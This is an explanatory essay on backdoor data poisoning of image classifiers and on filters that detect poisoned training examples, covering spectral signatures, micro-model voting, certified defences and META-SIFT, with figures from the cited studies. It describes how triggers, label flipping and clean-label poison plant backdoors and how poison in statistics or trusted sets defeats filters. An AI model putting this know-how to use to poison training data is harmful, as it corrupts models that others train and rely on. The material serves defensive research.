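# Filtering poisoned training data with a model trained on the same data

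## How a network's features are used to find poisoned examples

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters training examples to partly control the behaviour of a model trained on them. In a backdoor attack, the model handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output the attacker chose in advance. Ordinary testing does not catch this because ordinary test data do not contain the trigger.

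CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class and 10,000 test images in total. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added 250 airplane photographs labeled "bird" to the training data, each with a single grey pixel near the bottom right that a viewer could mistake for a bit of cloud. A network trained on the mixture classified 92.27% of the ordinary test images correctly, against 92.67% for a network trained on clean data, which was too close to reveal the poisoning. But when they put the grey pixel on 1,000 airplane photographs from the test set, the poisoned network classified 74.2% of them as birds, compared with 1.2% for a clean network.

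The grey pixel is the trigger, "bird" is the target class, the 250 added airplanes are the poisoned examples, and the backdoor is the link the network has learned between the pixel and the label. This backdoor is rather weak. Tran and colleagues count a backdoor as properly learned only when its success rate reaches about 90%, and with other triggers and pairs of classes, 250 poisoned images gave them rates as high as 99.8%.

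If the owner of the data found and deleted the 250 airplanes, a network trained on the rest would not learn the backdoor. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) says that this kind of screening is a dominant defence before training and that it often uses representations a network has learned.

### What a representation is

Tran and colleagues tried their detection method directly on raw pixels and found the signal too weak, even without the random flips and shifts that normally move the mark around during training. Photographs of birds differ from one another in so many ways that one grey pixel does not stand out.

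Filters look at what a neural network computes from each image. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2022) write a classifier of this kind as *l* ∘ *h*, where the feature extractor *h* is every layer before the last and *l* is the last layer, which is linear. For an image *x*, the extractor produces a vector *h*(*x*), called the image's representation or features. This vector has 64 entries in the small network that Dey and Islam (2026) trained in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, while the image itself has 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). For each class, the linear layer has a weight vector *w* and a constant *b*, and it computes the score *w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*. The classifier picks the class with the highest score.

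The simplicity of that last layer matters. For a marked airplane to come out as "bird" rather than "airplane", its features must satisfy

$$(w_{\text{bird}} - w_{\text{airplane}}) \cdot h(x) + (b_{\text{bird}} - b_{\text{airplane}}) > 0$$

and the same airplane without the pixel has to fall on the other side of this boundary, or the network would get ordinary airplanes wrong. The weights are identical in the two cases, so whatever tells the two images apart has to happen inside *h*. Training must make one grey pixel carry the representation across the boundary, and since all 250 images have the same pixel, it will probably carry them in much the same direction. Nothing obliges them to land among the real birds. The bird side of the boundary is enough.

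In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) plotted the features of poisoned images after ordinary training and found that the images formed their own cluster under both attacks they tried. Many filters look for such a cluster. But Qi and colleagues point out that the separation can fade when the attacker adds very little poison, and that an attacker who knows about it can suppress it.

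### What the defender knows

*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoors that enter through third-party data, a third-party training platform, or a third-party model. Filtering the training set applies to the first case, where the attacker controls the dataset but no later step, though Tran and colleagues assume that the attacker may know the network's architecture and the training algorithm. The defender has all of the data and can train any network on it as many times as they like.

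Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, describe a typical defender, who does not know the trigger, the target class, the type of attack, the number of poisoned examples, or even whether there are any. In the airplane example, a filter therefore has to treat all ten classes alike, and somebody has to decide how many images to delete without knowing how many are poisoned.

Some published filters require information that a defender may not have. The algorithm of Tran and colleagues takes an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples as an input. SPECTRE, a later filter of the same family, uses the number of poisoned examples to set how many examples it removes, and Dey and Islam point out that no defender knows this number. When Yang and colleagues compared SPECTRE with their own method, they gave it both the true number and the target class. Results obtained this way apply to a defender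 who has that information, and they should be discounted when compared with results from a filter run with guessed values.

Defences also differ in whether they assume the defender has a trusted set, a small collection of examples believed to be clean. Yang and colleagues assume 30 images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10; Qi and colleagues use as few as 500 in total; Dey and Islam assume none. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) describes a defender whose data all come from the web or outside vendors. The defender must then select the trusted set from the suspect data, and a single poisoned example in it was enough to defeat a state-of-the-art detector.

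### Kinds of poison, and how to measure a filter

The 250 airplanes are dirty-label poison because they are pictures of airplanes labelled "bird". In a clean-label attack, the attacker would instead alter 250 of the genuine bird pictures and leave their labels alone. A patient person could find the mislabelled airplanes by looking, but would see nothing wrong with the altered birds. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of clean-label poisons. But clean-label attacks are harder to make work. Yang and colleagues left three of their four clean-label attacks out of the experiments on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes, because no configuration they tried got above 80% success.

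Dirty-label poison does not have to contain the trigger either. In the FLIP attack, which Dey and Islam study, the attacker changes 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels but none of the images, so a filter that searches the images for a trigger cannot find the poison. The trained network still classifies 99.7% of triggered test images from the chosen source class as the attacker's class.

The poison rate is the share of examples that are poisoned, and it can be measured against one class or the whole dataset. Tran and colleagues give a rate of 5% for their 250 poisoned images because they measure them against the 5,000 bird images. The same 250 images are 0.5% of the whole dataset of 50,250. Attacks on much larger datasets can succeed at far lower rates. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report that attacks on CLIP,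 a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions, can succeed when 0.01% of the whole training set is poisoned, or 100 examples per million.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class, 74.2% in the airplane example. A clean network also makes mistakes, so the rate after filtering should be compared with a clean network's rate, not with zero. Dey and Islam trained on clean labels and measured a rate of 0.1% for trucks classified as deer and 6.1% for dogs classified as cats. A 6% success rate after filtering would therefore mean that the attack was fully removed for dogs and cats but only partly removed for trucks and deer.

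The filter's true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples it flags. Tran and colleagues delete 1.5 times as many images from each class as the number of poisoned ones they allow for. With that number set to the true 250, they delete 375 images from the bird class. The filter catches 193 of the 250 airplanes and misses 57, a true positive rate of 77.2%. The other 182 deleted images are real birds, 3.6% of the 5,000 in the dataset. But the defender doesn't know that birds are the target, so the algorithm applies the same rule to all ten classes. It then deletes 3,750 images, of which 3,557 are clean, almost all from classes with no poisoned examples. The false positive rate rises to 7.1% of the original 50,000 images.

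Han and colleagues list three requirements for a filter: the attack should fail, the final model should be about as accurate as one trained on clean data, and the filter should discard few examples. These requirements conflict, because discarding most of the dataset would stop nearly any attack but violate the third requirement.

### The train-filter-retrain cycle

The standard procedure, in the form that Tran and colleagues gave it, has four steps.

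1. Train a network on all 50,250 images and take every label at face value. The network learns birds, airplanes and the rest, and with them the grey pixel.
2. Pass every training image through the finished network once more, without changing any weights, and store its representation. With a 64-number layer like the one Dey and Islam used, the result is a table of 50,250 rows and 64 columns.
3. Group the rows by label, give each row a suspicion score, and delete the images with the highest scores. Tran and colleagues score an image by how far it lies from the average of its class along the direction in which the class varies most. Other filters check whether the images with the most similar features have the same label.
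4. Discard the network, which has the backdoor in it, and train a new one from random weights on the images that remain.

On the airplane data, the second network classified 92.64% of the ordinary test images correctly. It misclassified only 2.0% of the marked airplanes as birds, close to the 1.2% of a clean network, even though 57 poisoned images remained in its training set. But Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*, cite an attack on CIFAR-10 in which 50 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 90%, so a filter that misses a quarter of the poison may achieve very little against a stronger trigger.

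Qi and colleagues call this approach post-hoc because the defender lets the attack succeed and then looks for traces of it in the damaged model. They prefer that the defender intervene in the training itself, as in their own method, confusion training.

### Where the features come from

The cycle's first step poses a bootstrapping problem. To judge the data, the defender needs a network that turns images into informative vectors, but training that network requires data that somebody has already judged. Wang and colleagues observed in 2022 that the earlier methods they reviewed for cleaning a training set all relied on the features of a classifier fully trained on the possibly poisoned set.

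The filter could find the airplanes because the network had learned to react to the grey pixel. With other attacks, features learned from the poisoned data can be poor at separating poisoned examples from clean ones. Dey and Islam tested this on the FLIP attack, with labels flipped mostly from dog to cat. For each image, they took the 20 images with the most similar features and counted how many had a different label. They changed only the network that supplied the features. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The test scored 0.546, barely better than guessing, on features from the network trained on the flipped labels. It scored 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without any CIFAR-10 labels.

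Networks trained with labels can give good features for finding poisoned examples. In a control, the same small architecture scored 0.995 when trained on the correct labels. A real defender would not have this network, because anyone with the correct labels would not need a filter. The comparison covers one unusual attack with no trigger in the training images, and it does not overturn Tran and colleagues' findings on pixel triggers. It does show that the choice of network can make a very large difference even when everything else stays the same.

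A defender has three places to get features from, which differ in how much of the suspect data the network has been exposed to:

- The suspect model has learned from both the images and the labels under examination. It comes free with the first step of the cycle and its features fit the task, but the labels that the attacker chose have shaped them.
- A network trained on the same data without class labels has seen the images only. Wang and colleagues train theirs to give two altered copies of one picture similar vectors. A marked airplane differs from the original by a pixel, so it should end up among other airplanes, where a "bird" label looks out of place. The trigger is still there in the images that this network learns from.
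- An external extractor has seen neither. Han and colleagues train one on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of 100 classes, in order to judge CIFAR-10 images, while Dey and Islam take DINOv2 as they find it. The attacker's labels cannot reach such a network, but it has also had no reason to learn whatever the attacker added.

A defender can also combine an outside model with the suspect one. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use a ready-made CLIP model, which they describe as a "weak but clean classifier", to find labels that do not fit their pictures. For clean-label poison, where every label fits, they look for images that the suspect model has learned suspiciously well after only five passes over the data. CLIP may not be clean, since CLIP models can themselves be poisoned at a rate of 0.01%. When Xu and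 colleagues tested the defence with a backdoored CLIP, it still removed the suspect model's backdoor and did not transfer CLIP's backdoor to it.

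## Three ways a filter can depend on untrusted data

An attacker's data can reach a filter by routes other than the network that produces its features. In the airplane example, Tran and colleagues' filter computed the average of the "bird" class, and the direction in which that class varies most, from 5,250 rows. Airplanes made up 250 of those rows, or almost 5%, so the filter's standard for an ordinary bird was partly based on airplanes. If the defender had also picked a trusted set from the same data, a few marked airplanes could have ended up in it too.

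Untrusted data can enter a filter through the learned features, the statistics that define "normal", or the trusted set. In each case the filter relies on the data it is supposed to judge, but fixing one of these dependences leaves the others in place. When Dey and Islam switched to DINOv2, the flipped labels could no longer affect the features, but they could still affect the test, which compares an image's label with those of its neighbours. Han and colleagues also use an external extractor, and they judge each image against a small set verified by an expert. That set comes from the suspect dataset, so the filter depends heavily on the expert's judgment.

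### The circularity argument

Written out as an argument, the bootstrapping problem has three premises:

1. A filter needs a model of normal data.
2. A model of normal data needs clean data.
3. Clean data need a filter.

If all of the premises hold, a defender with only suspect data can never start filtering. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) assumes the defender is in this position, with no training example guaranteed clean and no independent clean dataset, and describes these assumptions as widely adopted. Yet many published filters work under these conditions at least some of the time, so at least one premise must be too strong.

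The claim that getting clean data requires a filter is the easiest to deny. Qi and colleagues suggest that defenders could take and label their own photographs for the reserved set that their method needs. But *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) notes that trusted data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender who could collect a lot of them would train only on those. Trusted data are therefore useful to a filter when there are too few to train on but enough to compare against. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) gives cases where even that many are impractical to collect. With crowdsourced video, for example, somebody would have to monitor the filming and uploading.

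The same premise also conflates two jobs a filter can do. One is to remove the poison, which requires finding nearly all of a few hundred bad images among 50,000. The other is to get some clean data, which requires finding only perhaps 1,000 good images, so the defender can ignore the other 49,000, good and bad alike. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the second job is much easier and can be done more accurately, and its defence starts from a few credible examples per class and expands outward. But it picks those first examples by how stable each one's position is across the layers of a network trained on the entire suspect dataset. This reduces the circularity without removing it, because the features still come from poisoned data.

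A filter could also model normal data without clean data. A single extreme value can shift an average a long way, but a few wrong values hardly move a median and usually don't change a majority vote at all. Methods that rely on this assume that the poison is a minority of the data, so the question is how large a minority they can tolerate.

A final possibility is that a filter doesn't need a model of normal data and only has to recognise what poison does to a model. A network that has learned the grey pixel reacts to it, and a defender can look for that reaction without knowing what birds look like. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) even strengthens the backdoor deliberately. It picks out a tiny number of clean examples by how they respond to perturbation, then trains a model to unlearn those examples while relearning all the others. It counts an example as clean if the resulting model misclassifies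 it, and as poison if the model still predicts its given label.

This reply works up to a point, but it has trouble with the target class. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), a reference model strongly biased toward the backdoor splits the data, and it rejects most of the clean target-class images along with the poison. Training on the accepted part alone gave a model with low ordinary accuracy. The method therefore needs an extra step to recover those images, which uses the features of an earlier, less biased reference model, where clean and poisoned images form two clusters. This means the method again relies on some knowledge of what the target class normally looks like.

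The poison also has to affect the model in the way the detector tests for. Zhang and colleagues studied users who take a ready-made network and train only the last layers on their own data. They poisoned 20% of the target class, and with no defence the attack succeeded 92.21% of the time with a patch trigger and 89.12% with a trigger blended into the whole image. Confusion training, the method of Qi and colleagues, still flagged none of the poison in either case, even with 1,000 clean images. The method relies on clean examples becoming hard to fit, but a large share of them stay easy when only the last layers can change.

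### Computing "normal" from poisoned data

This problem came up in network security before it came up with image classifiers. An anomaly detector learns what ordinary traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns the attack as ordinary and later misses it. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, call the lack of reliable labels for real traffic a "chicken-and-egg problem". Their detectors used runs of bytes in the packets as features, not features from a poisoned network, so the untrusted data could affect only what the detector learned as normal.

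They cut the training traffic into slices of a few hours and trained a separate small detector, a micro-model, on each. An attack tends to come in a burst, so it should contaminate the micro-models of a few slices and leave the rest alone. Every micro-model then judges every packet. With $L_i = 1$ when micro-model $i$ calls packet $P$ abnormal and $L_i = 0$ when it doesn't, the packet's score is

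$$\text{score}(P) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i$$

where the weights $w_i$ are either all equal or proportional to the number of packets behind each micro-model, and $W$ is their sum. Packets that score at most a threshold $V$ go into the cleaned training set, from which the defender trains the final detector. The others go into a model of abnormal traffic.

The threshold $V$ determines how much contamination the vote can tolerate. Suppose an attack has contaminated a share $N_p$ of equally weighted micro-models. Those micro-models call the attack normal and the others call it abnormal, so it scores $1 - N_p$, and the vote removes it as long as $N_p < 1 - V$. At $V = 0.35$, the vote removes the attack if it contaminates less than 65% of the slices. A low threshold can also remove rare but harmless packets, because they look abnormal to many micro-models.

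Cretu and colleagues tested this on about 500 hours of traffic from three web hosts, using 300 hours for 100 micro-models, 100 hours for the cleaned training set and 100 hours for testing. Without cleaning, a detector called Anagram caught no attack packets on any host. With cleaning, it caught all of them, with a false positive rate of at most 0.34%. A second detector, Payl, improved less evenly. On one host its detection rate rose from 0 to 76.76%, but its false positive rate also rose, from 0.84% to 6.64%. These figures use the value of $V$ that gave the best detection. A defender without labelled attacks could not choose it as precisely, though a similar range of values did well on all three hosts. The test traffic had only 70 to 99 attack packets per host, all from a handful of attacks on forum software.

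The method failed, as the arithmetic predicts, when Cretu and colleagues put one attack packet into every micro-model's slice and into the data for the final detector. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. They proposed that sites exchange models of abnormal traffic, reasoning that an attacker is unlikely to saturate several sites at once. When one site was poisoned and two were not, the exchange restored detection to 100%. This remedy relies on outside data, which the experiment assumed were good.

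Image datasets have no time axis, and poison in them need not come in bursts. If a defender randomly split the airplane data into 100 slices of about 500 images, each slice would hold two or three marked airplanes on average, and only about eight slices would have none. Two or three images may be too few for a small model to learn the pixel from, so the vote might still work, but the argument that relies on bursts would not apply.

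Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured what it costs to estimate "normal" from poisoned data. They compared a filter that knows the true centre of each class with one that has to estimate the centres from the data it is given. The true centres come from an oracle (nobody has them in practice), so that version serves as a yardstick. There are two classes, and a filter keeps an example $x$ with label $y$ only if it passes two tests:

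$$\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert \le r_y \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lvert\langle x-\mu_y,\ \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle\rvert \le s_y$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the centre of the example's own class and $\mu_{-y}$ is the centre of the other class. The left-hand test, the sphere, removes examples too far from their own centre. The right-hand test, the slab, measures distance only along the line joining the two centres, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart. The thresholds $r_y$ and $s_y$ might be set to remove 30% of the data, for example.

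The attacker here knows the clean data and the defence, and wants to raise the overall error rate of a simple linear classifier, not to plant a backdoor. One task was telling handwritten 1s from 7s using raw pixels, and the other was telling dogs from fish using features from an existing image network, Inception-v3, so the suspect data did not shape the features in either case. With the true centres, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the error above 4%, even when the poison equalled 30% of the clean data. They also certified upper bounds of 7% and 10% for the two tasks. With estimated centres and the same amount of poison, the error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and to 22% on dogs and fish.

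Suppose the two classes are the same size and all the poison has one label. Poison amounting to 30% of the clean data then makes up 0.30/(0.50 + 0.30), or 37.5%, of that class, and moves the class's estimated centre 37.5% of the way toward the poison's mean. This rotates the line between the two centres, and the slab rotates with it. In the attack on the digits, nearly all of the poison was at one point far beyond the other class's centre. The true slab would have rejected it there, but the rotated slab accepted it, and the sphere alone was not enough to stop it.

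The effect is much smaller at low rates. Under the same assumptions, poison amounting to 5% of the clean data moves the centre only about 9% of the way, and Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both tasks as safe up to that amount. The 250 airplanes are in this range. But backdoor experiments often use far more poison, up to a third of the target class in some tests, and at those rates the estimated centre of the class is an unreliable reference point.

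A filter that knows the true centres can also fail. On a dataset of film reviews, attacks got past this oracle and raised the error from 12% to 23% with only 3% poison. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the data having tens of thousands of dimensions (words), many of them irrelevant, which leave an attacker a lot of room inside the region the filter permits.

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) studies a practical substitute for the oracle, in which the defender computes the centres once from a separate initial set. The attacker may know the centres and thresholds but cannot change them by adding poison later. The filter still depends on the initial set being clean.

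### When poison gets into the trusted set

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), the later version of *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset*, tested five defences that need trusted examples, first with a clean trusted set and then with some poisoned examples added to it. The datasets were CIFAR-10, handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB).

| Defence and its job | Trusted set | Measure | Clean set | Poisoned examples added | Contaminated set | No defence or guessing |
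|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: flags poisoned images | 100 CIFAR-10 images | Poison flagged | 99.95% | 1 | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD: tells backdoored networks from clean ones | 1,000 digits | AUROC | 99.92% | 10 | 62.78% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse: removes a backdoor from a trained network | 1,000 traffic signs | Attack success (lower is better) | 18.83% | 30 | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU: removes a backdoor from a trained network | 1,000 traffic signs | Attack success (lower is better) | 12.58% | 8 | 81.82% | 97.4% |
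| MW-Net: trains despite wrong labels | 100 CIFAR-10 images | Test accuracy | 91.18% | 20 | 81.84% | 69.99% |

With one poisoned image in a hundred, the frequency detector did far worse than deleting images at random, which suggests that it learned from that image to treat the trigger as a mark of clean data. Zeng and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference between the two backdoor-removal methods. Both methods put a reconstructed trigger on some of the trusted images and retrain the network to classify them correctly, so that it unlearns the link between the trigger and the wrong label. I-BAU does this to fewer images, so a few poisoned images that reinforce the link can outweigh them more easily.

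How much the purity of the set matters depends on the defence. Han and colleagues describe this experiment as showing that performance collapses when less than 1% of the set is poisoned. That slightly overstates the result, because only I-BAU was tested at that level. MW-Net was tested with 20% of the set poisoned, and it lost about nine points of accuracy but still did almost twelve points better than no defence.

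Manual inspection is unlikely to give a defender a pure set. Zeng and colleagues had 48 professional labellers from three companies inspect 16 poisoned versions of a 1,000-image set, each with 100 poisoned images. The labellers missed most of the clean-label poison and flagged 9.13% of the clean images. They did much better on dirty-label backdoor images, missing only 10.8%. But if a defender trusted every image that passed, about 818 clean images and 11 dirty-label poisoned ones would get through from a set of 1,000. Roughly 1.3% of the trusted set would be poison, more than the 1% that ruined the frequency detector. For clean-label poison, the share would be about 9.5%, hardly better than the 10% in the raw data.

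Automatic scores were no more reliable. Zeng and colleagues tried five, including Tran and colleagues' score, which they used to choose the least suspicious images instead of the most suspicious. They picked 100 images from each class and counted how many from the target class were clean. Against Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, 94% were clean, compared with 90% for a random choice. Against images with flipped labels, 82.7% were clean, compared with 83.3% for a random choice. None of the five scores reliably selected clean images across attacks.

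Han and colleagues respond by dropping the requirement that the verified set contain only clean images. An inspection careful enough to confirm that some images are clean will also find some that are poisoned, and they keep both kinds, each with its verdict. The filter scores a suspect image by averaging the verdicts on the verified images, giving more weight to those with more similar features. Known poison also helps the filter locate where in the feature space poison is likely to be, whereas a filter with a purely clean set can only flag whatever is unusual. The weak point is that an inspector may mistake a clean-label poison for a clean image and add it to the set with the wrong verdict. Han and colleagues assume slow forensic work on each image, so they want the set to be small.

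### How META-SIFT selects clean examples

META-SIFT, by Zeng and colleagues, tries to extract a clean trusted set from a poisoned dataset without outside help. A network trained only on clean images has not learned to associate a grey pixel with the label "bird", so its loss (prediction error) is high on an airplane that has the pixel and is labelled "bird". If the defender splits the data so that a network trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, the split should separate clean images from poisoned ones.

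Written out, the method looks for a part $B$ of the dataset $D$ such that

$$B^* = \arg\max_B \sum_{z \in D\setminus B} L(\theta^*(B), z) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(B) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z\in B} L(\theta, z)$$

$L(\theta, z)$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on example $z$. The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training on $B$. The outer problem chooses $B$ so that the network does worst on the examples left out. $B$ must contain the same number of examples from every class and at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the dataset, where $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the poison rate.

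The size condition is needed because a network trained only on poison would also do badly on clean data, so the loss alone doesn't show which part is clean. The filter therefore assumes that the larger part is clean. Zeng and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.5.

Nobody can solve this directly, since it would mean training a network for every possible split of 50,000 images. Zeng and colleagues therefore give each image a weight between 0 and 1 instead of placing it on one side or the other. To avoid adjusting 50,000 weights separately, they use a very small second network, with 100 nodes, that reads an image's loss and puts out its weight. The classifier first makes one pass over all the data with every weight at 1. The classifier and the weighting network then go through the data once more together, in small batches, and for each batch the method does the following:

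1. It makes a trial update of the classifier, using the current weights.
2. It selects some of the classifier's last few layers for the next step, which saves computation.
3. It adjusts the weighting network, with the aim that the images with low weights should be the ones on which the trial classifier does badly. (The printed formula subtracts the gradient here, which read literally would lower that loss instead of raising it.)
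4. It discards the trial update and updates the real classifier with the new weights.

Zeng and colleagues repeat this with different random seeds, usually five times. Each resulting pair of networks then assigns a weight to a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of every image. The researchers average each image's weights and select the highest-weighted images from each class.

On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues selected 1,000 images under each of twelve attack settings, with poison rates of up to a third of the target class or a fifth of the whole dataset. None of the selected images was poisoned in any of the three runs per setting. The results were the same on traffic signs, celebrity faces and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They also held at lower poison rates, but this is weaker evidence because, with 1% of the target class poisoned,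 more than a third of random 100-image samples from that class would contain no poison.

The selected images also worked about as well as a truly clean set in two defenses. With them as its trusted set, the frequency detector flagged 88.54% of one kind of poison, compared with 89.27% with a truly clean set and 44.88% with a random sample of the suspect data. I-BAU cut the attack success rate on traffic signs to 10.65% with the selected images, compared with 12.58% with a truly clean set and 96.55% with a random sample.

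META-SIFT selects trusted examples and does not identify the poisoned ones. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* criticises it for this, because a defender would need the poison rate or a guessed threshold to turn its weights into a list of poisoned images. It is fairer to judge META-SIFT by the trusted examples it supplies, but it can supply only a limited number. On traffic signs, it could select around 4,000 images, a tenth of the dataset, before including any poisoned by flipped labels, and about 2,000 when the poison was a clean-label backdoor. Zeng and colleagues say that is plenty for most defences but too few to train a good model on directly.

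The selection got worse once clean images were no longer the majority. The selected images contained no poison at a poison rate of 40%, measured in the target class or the whole dataset depending on the attack, but at 50% they contained between about a quarter and two thirds as much as a random choice would have. Zeng and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to control half of a dataset, which is reasonable for the whole of CIFAR-10. But the majority assumption has to hold within each class, and an attacker could much more easily control half of one small class.

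META-SIFT also assumes that a network trained on clean data will predict the labels of poisoned images poorly. This is clearly true for an airplane labelled "bird". It is less obvious for a real bird with a faint alteration, and META-SIFT finds fewer trustworthy images under clean-label attack, which is consistent with that concern. Zeng and colleagues tested the assumption by disguising poisoned images so that a cleanly trained network would predict their labels well. META-SIFT still selected 1,000 clean images every time. But the disguise cut the clean-label attack's success rate from 100% to 5.78%, so META-SIFT's result against that attack means little. Its result against the dirty-label patch attack is more convincing, because that attack kept a success rate of 88.92% under the disguise.

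## Features from a model trained on the poisoned data

META-SIFT tries to build a reference network that never learns the backdoor. In an older family of filters, the defender instead trains on all of the data, lets the network learn the backdoor, and then uses that same network to look for the images that caused it. A network that has learned the backdoor can make the poisoned images easier to find.

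In the airplane example, only the grey pixel predicts the label of the 250 poisoned images, so training corrects the network's mistakes on them by strengthening its response to the pixel. Training doesn't strengthen the response to differences among real birds in the same way, because those differences do little to separate birds from other classes. A mark that barely changes an image's 3,072 pixel values can therefore change its representation a lot. Tran and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a theorem.

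Poison is *absorbed* when the model has learned to use its trigger, and the attack success rate roughly measures how well the model has learned it. If the intuition is right, the better poison is absorbed, the easier it should be to find.

### The spectral signature

The filter handles one class at a time. It averages the representations $h(x_i)$ of the images in the class to get $\bar h$, and then finds the unit vector $v$ along which the representations vary most. (In linear algebra, $v$ is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are $h(x_i)-\bar h$.) Each image gets the score

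$$\tau_i = \big((h(x_i)-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

and the filter deletes the images with the highest scores. The square is there because the poison may lie on either side of the average.

Nothing in this procedure refers to a trigger. It works only if $v$ happens to point from the clean images towards the poisoned ones. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the class that is poisoned, $\Delta$ the difference between the mean representations of the clean and poisoned images, and $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ the covariances of the two groups, which describe how much each varies in every direction. The covariance of the whole class is then

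$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The first two terms are the ordinary variation inside each group. The third is the variation added by the difference between the groups' centres, and it lies entirely along $\Delta$. If it is large enough, the direction of greatest variation in the class will be close to the direction of the poison. Tran and colleagues call this a spectral signature.

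They also prove how large a gap is enough. If neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, the filter can separate them whenever

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here, "separate" means that some threshold along $v$ has less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean images beyond it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned images within it.

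With 250 airplanes among 5,250 images, $\varepsilon$ is 4.8% and the gap between the two centres must be at least about $11\sigma$. A threshold then exists that misses at most 11 airplanes and flags at most 238 birds. With only 25 airplanes among 5,025 images, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5% and the gap must be at least about $35\sigma$. The required gap grows as $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so it roughly triples when the poison is cut to a tenth. The same 25 images would need an even wider gap in a larger class.

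The figure of $11\sigma$ is high because the proof assumes nothing about the shape of each group's distribution. It uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a share $\sigma^2/t^2$ of a group can lie more than $t$ from its mean along a given line. To reduce that share to 4.8%, the threshold has to be $4.6\sigma$ from the centre of each group, so the centres must be $9.2\sigma$ apart along $v$. Because $v$ only approximates the direction of $\Delta$, the requirement rises to $11.2\sigma$.

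The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues call its constants somewhat arbitrary. If representations followed a bell curve, only about 5% of a group would lie more than $2\sigma$ from its mean, and a gap of around $4\sigma$ between the two groups' means could be enough to separate them.

The paper's measurements allow a rough check of the condition. Adding the marked airplanes moved the mean of the bird class by 6.19 units, which equals $\varepsilon$ times the gap between the means of the airplanes and the real birds. If the run had 500 airplanes (250 would not fit the other published figures), the gap was about 68 units. The real birds had a standard deviation of about 17 units along their widest direction, so the gap was roughly $4\sigma$, while the condition requires $8\sigma$ at that poison rate. The filter still caught 493 of the 500 airplanes in the corresponding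 experiment.

### Absorption in the original experiments

The lemma says what happens when the gap is wide, but not when training will produce a wide gap. For that, the best evidence in the original paper is a set of 36 runs on CIFAR-10, which varied the trigger, the pair of classes and the number of poisoned images. A selection:

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before filtering | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Attack success on a clean network |
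|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Bird, other trigger and source class | 250 | 87.8% | 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Cat, other trigger and source class | 500 | 99.0% | 4 | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

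In the 18 runs with 250 poisoned images, the filter generally worked better when the attack was more successful. It never left more than one poisoned image in the 12 runs where the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, but it left between 1 and 57 in the six runs where the attack succeeded less than 90% of the time. The relationship is not exact. The filter left only one image from an attack with 87.8% success, but four out of 500 from one with 99.0% success.

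Tran and colleagues repeated the experiment with VGG, a different network design, and found the same relation. In the three VGG runs below 90% success, 23, 12 and 9 of the 500 poisoned images remained, and no more than two remained in any of the other 15 runs.

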